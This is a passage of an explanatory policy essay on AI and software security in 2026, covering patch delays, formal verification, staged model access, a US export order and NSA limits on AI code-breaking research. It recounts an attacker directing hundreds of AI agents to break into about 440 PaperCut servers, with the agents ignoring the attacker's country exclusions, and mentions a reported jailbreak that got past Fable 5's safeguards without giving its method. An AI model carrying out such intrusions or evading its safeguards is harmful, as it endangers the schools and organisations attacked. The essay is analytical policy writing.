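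The comparison with Chinese firms is especially unreliable here. Public evidence that attackers have exploited a flaw in a Chinese product first appears a median of 175 days after disclosure, while for the Glasswing firms it typically appears the same day. A count that stops after one or three months therefore misses most attacks on Chinese products. For the period Mosk studied, the count included only eight exploited Chinese flaws, against 59 at the Glasswing firms.

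Outside researchers also responded, by shifting their work to other companies' software. Large companies pay these researchers rewards, known as bug bounties, for reporting flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 of them, who did not have Mythos Preview. A researcher who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the products of other vendors outside China. Some of the benefit may therefore have reached companies that never had the model.

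The change per person was small. Even people who had done most of their work on Glasswing software reported only about one fewer flaw in it every two years, and part of that decline may have started before the launch. So many newcomers also arrived that total outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled.

Mosk could see when a company released a fix but not when its customers installed it. Customers who ignore the updates are no safer, even if the company doubles its disclosures.

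### The PaperCut attacks

The patch gap is the time between a flaw becoming known and the fix reaching vulnerable machines. Just Security puts the delay between a patch's release and its installation at weeks to months, and argues that this is untenable when attackers can exploit a new flaw within minutes or hours.

An attack on PaperCut, a program that schools, libraries and offices use to manage printing, shows how little time defenders can have to install a patch. PaperCut's maker published emergency patches for two flaws on 27 August 2026. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws, according to SC Media, so the patches came too late for some victims. The mass attack came five days later. GreyNoise, a security firm that watches attackers through a network of decoy machines, reconstructed it almost minute by minute.

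| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its security advisory |
| 31 August, 14:45 UTC | An attacker, probably Russian-speaking, starts work from the advisory and the patch |
| 31 August, 18:40 | First break-in at a real organisation |
| 1 September, 08:30 | AI agents begin the full campaign and enter 11 organisations in 26 seconds |
| 1 September, 09:30 | 78 organisations entered |
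| 2 September | Last break-ins that GreyNoise recorded |

The attacker entered at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half were in education. A single person, or possibly a small group, directed hundreds of AI agents. The agents ran in Codex, OpenAI's software for letting a model carry out tasks on a computer, but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek instead of OpenAI's own. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its leading models, so the limits American companies place on their customers did not hinder the attacker.

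The attacker did not fully control the agents. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, including Russia, China and Brazil, but 20 of the 440 servers were in countries on the list.

An owner who installed the patch within four days was safe from this attacker. The worked example with AI on both sides gave the same deadline, though its numbers were invented. Most British businesses had no policy of installing updates within two weeks, and even that policy would have been too slow.

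Ordinary precautions limited the damage. GreyNoise saw the attacker take control of the wider network at only 12 organisations, partly because the attacker had not yet returned to many of the others. A Cloudflare firewall blocked the attack on at least one target. Restricting the best models would not have helped the schools, because the attacker did not need one. Once a patch is public, attackers can use a weaker model to work out how to attack people who haven't installed it.

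### What would play the part of Let's Encrypt

Let's Encrypt spread HTTPS by automating a tedious job that people had little reason to do. Patching involves two such jobs. A maintainer, often a volunteer, has to review each report and prepare the fix, and then the owner of every affected machine has to install it.

AI can already do much of the maintainers' work, but someone has to pay for it. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that some of the necessary tools be made open source and that Congress fund diagnosis and patching by important nonprofits. The sums could be modest. The $3 million or so that Let's Encrypt spent in 2018 would pay for two and a half searches like OpenAI's search of Linux. It would not also cover the engineers who must check the results, and Linux is one of many thousands of projects.

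Some software already installs fixes automatically. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox with the help of Mythos Preview. Firefox updates itself on most people's computers, so most users got those fixes without doing anything. Companies that run software on their own servers, as Google does with Gmail, can fix a flaw for every user at once. Self-updating programs and online services make up a large share of the software ordinary people use.

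Patching a school's print server is harder than renewing a certificate. A renewed certificate is a small file in a standard format, so installing it rarely affects anything else. A patch changes how a program behaves and may stop it working with the school's other systems. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at airports and hospitals. Administrators therefore have good reason to test updates before installing them, even if testing delays a patch.

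The closest equivalent to Let's Encrypt would be a free service that tests each fix on a copy of the owner's system, installs it if nothing breaks, and reverses it if something later does. AI agents might be able to do this, because the work is mostly reading error messages and adjusting settings. But the service would need administrative control of a vast number of machines, so it would attract the same attackers as a database of everyone's encryption keys. In 2020 Russian spies reached thousands of organisations by hiding malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds.

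No service could patch a device whose maker has stopped issuing updates. Home routers are a common example, and often the only fix is to buy another one. Many of the exploited flaws in Mosk's Chinese group were in routers and cameras, which criminals take over in large numbers and use together.

### Proofs in place of patches

However many flaws defenders find and patch, an attacker may still discover one they missed. Formal verification can rule out a whole class of flaws. An engineer writes a specification, which states precisely what the program must do or must never do, and then proves mathematically that the program satisfies it for every possible input.

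Testing can't cover every possible input except in tiny programs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A proof covers them all by reasoning about the code. Suppose a program reads item *i* from a list of *n* items, numbered from 0 to *n* − 1. Reading past the end of the list is a memory error, the type of mistake behind many serious flaws. If the code always checks that *i* is at least 0 and less than *n* before this read, the error cannot happen, whatever the input.

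A real proof has many steps of this kind. A small program called a proof checker verifies each one, so people have to trust the checker and the specification, but not the person or AI that wrote the proof.

Verification is the closest to encryption of all the defences against AI-assisted attack. Once a proof rules out a class of flaw, an attacker will not find one, however much computing power they use. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula for flaws that only attackers know about, *N* is zero. The guarantee is in one respect better than a cipher's, because nobody has proved that the ciphers in use are unbreakable. Verification also reduces the harm from slow patching, since an owner who has installed the verified version will not need an urgent fix for each new memory error.

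The obstacle to formally verifying software was the labour it required. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. At the same rate, Linux's roughly 40 million lines would take more than 90,000 person-years. Until recently, engineers therefore reserved verification for small, critical pieces of software. Chrome and Firefox, for example, have for years included some verified cryptographic code, which users received in ordinary updates.

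AI has reduced the work needed to prove security properties of software. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of such properties for 123 open-source libraries, in work done with a partner called Theorem. Other programs reuse a library's code, so one proof can benefit many products. In some cases a bug made the property false, and Claude had to patch the bug before it could prove the property.

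The proofs cover much less than the word "verified" might suggest. One shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V, a family of computer chips, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It applies only to single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, and doesn't cover other code that a company combines with the library.

A proof of memory safety also doesn't rule out other kinds of flaws. Memory errors made up about a third of the Glasswing firms' flaws before the launch. Ruling out most of the others would require different specifications, some of which are hard to write. "The program never reads past the end of a list" is easy to state precisely, but "only the right people can see a patient's file" requires someone to define who the right people are, including, for example, a locum doctor who started that morning. If the definition is wrong,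 a program can satisfy it and still show the file to someone who shouldn't see it.

Even experts leave gaps in what they prove. In 2017 researchers broke WPA2, the standard way of encrypting Wi-Fi, by attacking an exchange that others had published a proof about. The proof was correct but did not cover the step that failed. Verification also can't protect against a stolen password, a bribed employee or a fault in the chip. And programmers have to repair the proof whenever they change the program, though AI should make that easier too.

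Verified software does well against the six conditions from the encryption record. Attackers gain nothing from extra effort within the limits of what has been proved, copies are free, the protection works against unknown attackers, and a few companies could build it into the products everyone uses. But 123 libraries are a tiny share of the code in use. Replacing the rest will take years, and meanwhile attackers can use the same AI models on the old code.

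### Staged access

Staged access, as in Glasswing, means giving a capable model to vetted defenders before, or instead of, the general public. OpenAI's restrictions were looser at first. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes an OpenAI pilot that began in February alongside stronger safeguards for ordinary users. In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to all its customers and relied on the safeguards to block dangerous requests. Lawfare explains that security staff who proved their identity could have the safeguards relaxed.

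OpenAI restricted access to its models more tightly as they improved. It gave specialised models to vetted defenders in May and August. In August it also delayed a more general model, Astra, which had reached critical hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber, announced on 5 November, went only to selected customers in OpenAI's Daybreak Red programme. OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability "Critical", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026). The limit reflected a fear that attackers could use the model to make their attacks much more powerful, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

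The difference between access tiers can be very large. InternetUA reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of a set of tasks based on flaws in three widely used programs, while GPT-6 Astra, with a lower level of trusted access, refused all of them. A defender in the wrong tier might get no help from the model with such tasks, and Hugging Face's investigators were in roughly that position during the July intrusion.

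Saxe, who has had a long career in security, argues for wide release in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, an article written in response to the US export order of June 2026. In Saxe's experience, the testers companies hire to try to break into their networks nearly always succeed. If attackers can already get in when they choose, a larger supply of unknown flaws helps them little. Saxe notes that successful attacks had not surged since capable AI tools arrived. Defenders have far more to gain, because they have years of neglected work that agents could do.

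Saxe also argues that nobody knows in advance who will build the best defensive tools. Students and professors did much of the early work on fuzzing, and restricting a model to large companies would exclude their successors. People argued over encryption in the 1990s and later over hacking tools such as Metasploit, and in Saxe's view these tools all helped defenders more than attackers.

Some of this fits Mosk's findings. The number of zero-days in Glasswing products did not change noticeably, as one would expect if attackers already had enough of them. But Mosk studied a period in which attackers did not have Mythos Preview, so the results can't show what would have happened with it. Saxe also wrote before the PaperCut campaign, in which AI let one attacker enter hundreds of organisations in three days. Attackers in June 2026 may have been shorter of staff than of flaws to exploit, and AI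 can do the work of extra staff for both attackers and defenders.

The encryption precedent is weaker than Saxe suggests, since a cipher does not help anyone break into a network. Fuzzers and Metasploit are closer comparisons, but they took skill to use, which limited how many attackers could benefit. Saxe accepts that locking a model down may someday make sense, and wants the decision to depend on evidence.

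A better argument against staged access is that it is unfair. R Street, a free-market think tank, complains that Glasswing and OpenAI's programme have favoured large, well-known companies. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, makes a similar point about the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Big companies depend on their code, but the volunteers have no security budget and will be targets when attackers get comparable tools. Excluding Chinese firms also affects the many people outside China who own Chinese phones and routers.

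These reasons support widening the vetted group but don't show that everyone should have the model. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call the companies' programmes important but limited in scope, and want the federal government to lead an expansion. Volunteers who maintain programs used by millions are not hard to identify, and OpenAI could vet them before it vets more banks.

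How long staged access can protect anyone depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In mid-2026, the best closed models were still well ahead at finding new flaws. On ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, according to US government figures that Mosk cites. Lawfare published an argument that restriction is already pointless because freely available models are now very useful for attacks, which is true of attacks like the one on PaperCut.

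The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models lag the leading models by four to seven months. At that rate, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview, which launched in April 2026, would arrive between August and November 2026. It may take longer, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. The same lag would put an equivalent of GPT-6 Cyber between March and June 2027. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months is at the upper end of the Institute's range.

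That is a useful head start for a company like Google, which can find its own flaws and update its own products, but a school that takes three months to update its print server will lose most of it before installing the patch. Lawfare compares restrictions without preparation to China's zero-Covid policy, which kept the virus out for two years while many elderly people remained unvaccinated, and ended in a wave of deaths.

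## Government restrictions on AI models and AI code-breaking in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly decided which defenders would get their strongest models first. In June 2026 the US government took that decision away from Anthropic for 18 days through export controls, the kind of rule it had once applied to encryption. By December officials were also considering limits on using AI to find weaknesses in encryption.

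### The export order of 12 June

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Fable and Mythos models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5 to a smaller group with some of those safeguards removed.

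The government worried that a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, might let someone use Fable 5 to find unknown software flaws and write exploits for them. A briefing from another law firm, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites press reports that an American company had warned senior officials about such a method. Anthropic called the problem narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

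The department relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking capabilities gave the concern about military intelligence use a factual basis.

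They are less sure that either power covered everything in the letter. The department had never treated a model itself as a controlled item. A rule from January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered only model weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export if the software itself stayed where it was. A bill pending in Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from everywhere. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

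### Why the models went offline for everyone

The letter applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it, known as a "deemed export".

An online service usually has no record of its users' nationality, and many requests to a model don't come from a logged-in person. For example, a hospital's scheduling program might send questions to Fable 5, and a Canadian nurse might read the answers. To comply with the government's letter, Anthropic would have had to know about the nurse. It announced that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

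On 26 June the department sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable even though it had more safeguards. The government was now deciding access by user, and it probably worried less about a vetted power company using a model with fewer safeguards than about the general public using one that someone knew how to jailbreak. On the same day, another developer limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

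The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards.

### Whether the order worked

The order stopped foreigners from using the models. It was easy to carry out because the models ran on Anthropic's servers and customers had no copies to keep. But it was hard to sustain for legal and commercial reasons, much as the encryption export rules had been by 1999. It rested on untested law and cut off American customers who had done nothing wrong, and the government abandoned it in less than three weeks.

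Another view is that the government used the order to extract a safety improvement. The sequence of events fits this view well, since officials objected to a jailbreak, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, and the order then ended. But the government may not have needed an order. Ten days earlier, an executive order had set up a voluntary process for the government and AI companies to work together on releases, and the other developer held back its new models at the government's request. Anthropic also had its own reasons to fix a weakness that another company had reported to senior officials. The order may have sped up the repair, but there is no way to tell by how much, and every customer lost the models in the meantime.

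On either view, defence did not replace a ban in this episode. A safeguard that makes a model refuse certain requests still restricts users, and it does not fix anyone's software. The government exchanged a broad restriction for a narrower one, which works only until someone finds another jailbreak or an open-weight model reaches the same ability. On recent figures, open-weight models take several months to catch up.

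### What the agencies and companies announced in December

The December dispute began on 2 December, when the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office publicly warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies said these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by a future quantum computer.

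Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call that day. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery and also saw no immediate threat, according to a report in The Register cited in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave the fullest official account in a joint statement on 5 December. They wrote that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

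No official statement names an affected algorithm. The NSA's guidance lists methods that operators should find and replace, including some that protect websites, sign software and secure cryptocurrencies. But the agency did not call any of them broken, and none has its approval for national security systems anyway. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, treats the list as a strong hint about which methods had been weakened. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident, because the NSA's earlier guidance preferred the same alternatives and the list might have looked the same without any new attack. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal", but he could not give details.

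Some of the alarm came from people confusing the undisclosed weaknesses with separate research that Anthropic had published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Anthropic said this research had no practical consequences for existing systems, and that the outside cryptographers who assessed it agreed. NIST probably added to the confusion late on 3 December, when it posted a statement that it was still confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian points out that the statement seemed to refer to the published lattice research and not to the private disclosures. On 5 December the two companies wrote that the undisclosed weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice research.

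### What anonymous sources reported

The research pauses are known only from the press. The main account, a Reuters report published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relies on two unnamed people, who said that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had stopped AI-powered cryptography research because the NSA asked them to. Only one of the two gave the date of Anthropic's pause. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI pointed to the joint statement, in which the companies did not mention a pause. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the order in which news outlets reported each part.

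| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| October | Anthropic puts its AI cryptography research on hold | One anonymous source |
| November | Google brings its work almost to a standstill | Anonymous sources |
| 30 November | The Information reports that OpenAI has paused work that could break encryption | Press report |
| 2 December | US agencies announce that AI companies have found weaknesses | Official statement |
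| 3 December | The *New York Times* reports that the NSA requested the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Press report |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic confirm that they found the weaknesses | Company statement |
| 6 December | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering wider restrictions | Anonymous sources |

Reuters' sources described three NSA proposals. People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance to do sensitive cryptography work. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The NSA would be the first to see any significant code-breaking result. The agency had shown the proposals to the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal rules, whom they would cover or who would enforce them.

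OpenAI and Anthropic had already adopted part of the second proposal. On 5 December they announced that they were strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models so the models would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

### What a mathematical shortcut does to the defence

The damage from a mathematical shortcut depends on how much work it saves. Suppose a method was meant to be as hard to break as searching for a 128-bit key. That search would cost about $5 quadrillion even if machine time became a billion times cheaper than in 1998. With machine time at that lower price, a shortcut that reduced the work to a 100-bit search would cut the cost to about $19 million, which a government could easily afford, and a reduction to 80 bits would cut it to $18. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody outside the small group with access to the findings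 knows how large the reduction is.

Cryptographers may call a method "broken" if an attack needs less work than it should, even when nobody could carry out the attack in practice. The official wording can be read in many ways. Valsorda suggests that a threat that is not "immediate and widespread" could still be an attack that only a few rich organisations, such as American or Chinese intelligence agencies, can carry out for now.

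A weakness like this damages the encryption precedent in one respect. Between 1976 and 2000, people argued over who could have encryption, and they assumed that it would work. In 2026 it may be failing, and it matters far more than it did then. When the export rules changed in 2000, most web pages were unencrypted and a broken cipher would have exposed relatively little. Now banking, phone calls, software updates and medical records all depend on a few mathematical problems staying hard.

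The episode doesn't show that the controls of the 1990s were right. Restricting encryption would not have made the mathematics stronger, and people without it would have been exposed to eavesdroppers in the meantime. The episode also supports part of the original case for open research, because people trust a cipher when attempts to break it have failed, and AI lets researchers make many more attempts.

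### Replacing the algorithms

The remedy is to switch to methods based on different mathematics. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) explains that the US government had already ordered this switch because of quantum computers. President Trump's executive order in June gave federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish everything else. After the December warning, those dates looked late. NIST promised a faster timetable, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own deadline forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

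The two main replacements are ML-KEM, which lets two machines agree on a shared key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures. Both rely on lattice problems, and a small example shows roughly why these are hard. Suppose the secret numbers are 3 and 5, and all arithmetic is done with remainders after division by 17. Twice the first plus seven times the second is 41, which leaves 7. Four times the first plus the second is 17, which leaves 0. Anyone who knew those two results could find the secrets with school algebra. But if each result is changed by one before it is published, giving 8 and 16, the same algebra produces the wrong answer, 4 and 0. With hundreds of secret numbers and many slightly wrong equations, no known method recovers the secrets in a practical amount of time.

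These methods have had less testing than the ones they replace, which is why the NSA's advice surprised Schneier (2026) in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Anthropic wrote that its November research should "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", the type that the new standards use. Valsorda finds it reassuring that, although the AI companies are evidently attacking the new standards as well, the best result they have published is theoretical.

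Engineers can reduce the risk by using old and new methods together. In a hybrid key exchange, two machines agree on one secret with each method and combine the secrets into a single key, so an eavesdropper has to break both methods. The NSA had long discouraged hybrids, but its December guidance allowed them, which Valsorda takes as a sign of how urgent the agency considers the move to new methods. For systems that cannot change yet, the guidance suggests larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys.

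Key agreement is more urgent to replace than signatures, because an eavesdropper can record traffic today and decrypt it later. Signatures are harder to replace, because a browser that accepts both old and new ones can still be fooled by a forged old one. Users are safe only once their software stops accepting the old kind. Export-grade keys caused similar trouble in 2015 because software still accepted them.

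Some of the switch should be quick because a few companies control the browsers, phones and hosting services that most people use, and Google and Mozilla have already accelerated their plans. The switch will take longer where no company is in charge. For example, nobody can send bitcoin's owners an update that moves their coins to a safer kind of signature, and the price of bitcoin fell sharply after the announcement. Military equipment could also be slow to change because it may stay in service for decades.

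Soghoian worries that people will panic and rush the work. Preparations for the year 2000 bug involved years of planning and testing, and a hurried change to network software can take down the systems it is supposed to protect. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to swap algorithms as the real measure of readiness. Hurst makes much the same point, since a future discovery may require another replacement. Encryption therefore now needs the repeated patching that makes software security difficult, though much less often than software does.

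### The case for delaying the research

The best reason to hold back code-breaking research is that migration takes time. Suppose hostile researchers have a constant chance of finding the same weakness at any time, and would need two years on average. If migration takes four years, the chance that they haven't found it by the end is e^(−4/2), or 14%. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how the two measures compare.

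| Average time for attackers to find the weakness | Length of migration | Chance that users switch in time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 years | 14% |
| 4 years | 4 years | 37% |
| 2 years | 1 year | 61% |
| 4 years | 1 year | 78% |

Halving attackers' speed helps, but here cutting migration time to a quarter helps more. The table also shows that a restriction is useful only if it slows attackers. Keeping the existing findings secret probably does that. The limits on customers might also do so, since criminals and foreign spies can be customers. Pausing the companies' own research slows attackers only if the results would otherwise leak or give rivals a useful hint.

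Even the public warning carried some of this risk, because any foreign laboratory could learn from it that there was something to find. But the government could hardly have persuaded people to hurry without giving them a reason.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports government control of this research. On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and thought it was right for officials to decide who sees such results and when. His position is reasonable, given that OpenAI has just found something it doesn't think it can safely publish, but it doesn't settle whether the NSA is the right agency to decide.

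### The case against

Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and predicted that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those figures are right, the pause would have used up about two thirds of the American lead. It would have used up about a third if the lead is closer to the six to seven months that Epoch AI estimated for open-weight models in October. Neither estimate of the lead measures skill at cryptography, and Chinese companies might not be looking for the same things.

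If Generous and colleagues are right about how cheaply AI agents can test ideas for factoring, most foreign groups with a good enough model could afford the research and would not need to ask the NSA.

A long pause could also hurt defenders, who need to know whether larger versions of old methods are safe as stopgaps and whether the lattice methods are secure enough for the widespread use they are about to get. If AI companies can't study these questions, users may move to a replacement whose flaws a foreign laboratory discovers first. Shafi Goldwasser, a prominent cryptographer whom OpenAI and Anthropic cite in their statement, argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

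Requiring clearances would exclude many of the people best able to help. Reuters' second source said some foreign cryptographers might be barred from reading their own work because it had been classified. The June order created the same problem until the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees.

The NSA's two jobs make the proposed first look especially awkward, because the agency can use a weakness to read foreign communications only until someone fixes it. Soghoian notes that the government's process for deciding whether to reveal flaws favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover mathematical attacks. He also raises the possibility that the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, though there is no public evidence that it did. To its credit, the agency urged everyone concerned to replace the vulnerable methods this time, but it had less to gain from silence once at least two companies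 had found the weaknesses independently.

*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro 2026), written for the think tank ITIF, cites the Clipper chip and the Dual EC generator as warnings. Dual EC is the better example because it gives people a reason to doubt the NSA's advice about cryptography. Matt Blaze found Clipper's flaw as an outsider, which supports Castro's case for open research, but NSA officials had given him the card he tested and agreed to let him publish. A researcher who needed a clearance might not get that permission.

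### How the 2026 restrictions compare with the 1990s

| | Encryption exports in the 1990s | The June 2026 order | The NSA's reported proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government restricts | Products that protect data | Use of two hosted models | Research that finds weaknesses in cryptography |
| Whether it can withdraw the capability | No, once people have copies | Yes, while one company holds the model | No, once somebody knows the method |
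| Cost to Americans | Weak encryption in ordinary software | Loss of both models | Less testing of the methods that protect them |
| Alternatives abroad | Free software and some foreign products | Other companies' models | Research by foreign laboratories |
| Outcome | Mostly abolished in January 2000 | Withdrawn after 18 days | Undecided in early December 2026 |

A provider can cut off access to a hosted model in an afternoon, whereas nobody could recall PGP once people had copied it. The June order is therefore far more enforceable than the 1990s controls were. Not every AI control is enforceable, though, because published model weights can't be recalled once copied either. The same is true of a mathematical attack, which might fit on a few pages and would be easy to email.

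Both export rules harmed Americans in much the same way. Neither Netscape, with its free browser, nor Anthropic could separate its foreign users from its American ones, so in practice the rules applied to everyone.

The proposed first look has a precedent in the NSA's voluntary reviews of cryptographers' papers around 1980. There are fewer leading AI companies now than there were cryptographers then, so the NSA can reach most of the American work with three requests. However, it now has to worry about foreign competitors with capable AI, which it did not in 1980.

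Companies also have different interests this time. The software industry fought the encryption rules because it feared losing foreign sales, and that pressure did more than anything else to end them. Anthropic lost customers from the first day of the June order, which ended within weeks. A limit on code-breaking research would cost AI companies little revenue because they don't sell the results. The pause frustrates cryptographers and some of the companies' own researchers, but they have much less influence in Washington than the software industry had in 1999. The NSA's restrictions could therefore last longer than the June order did, even if they are less effective.
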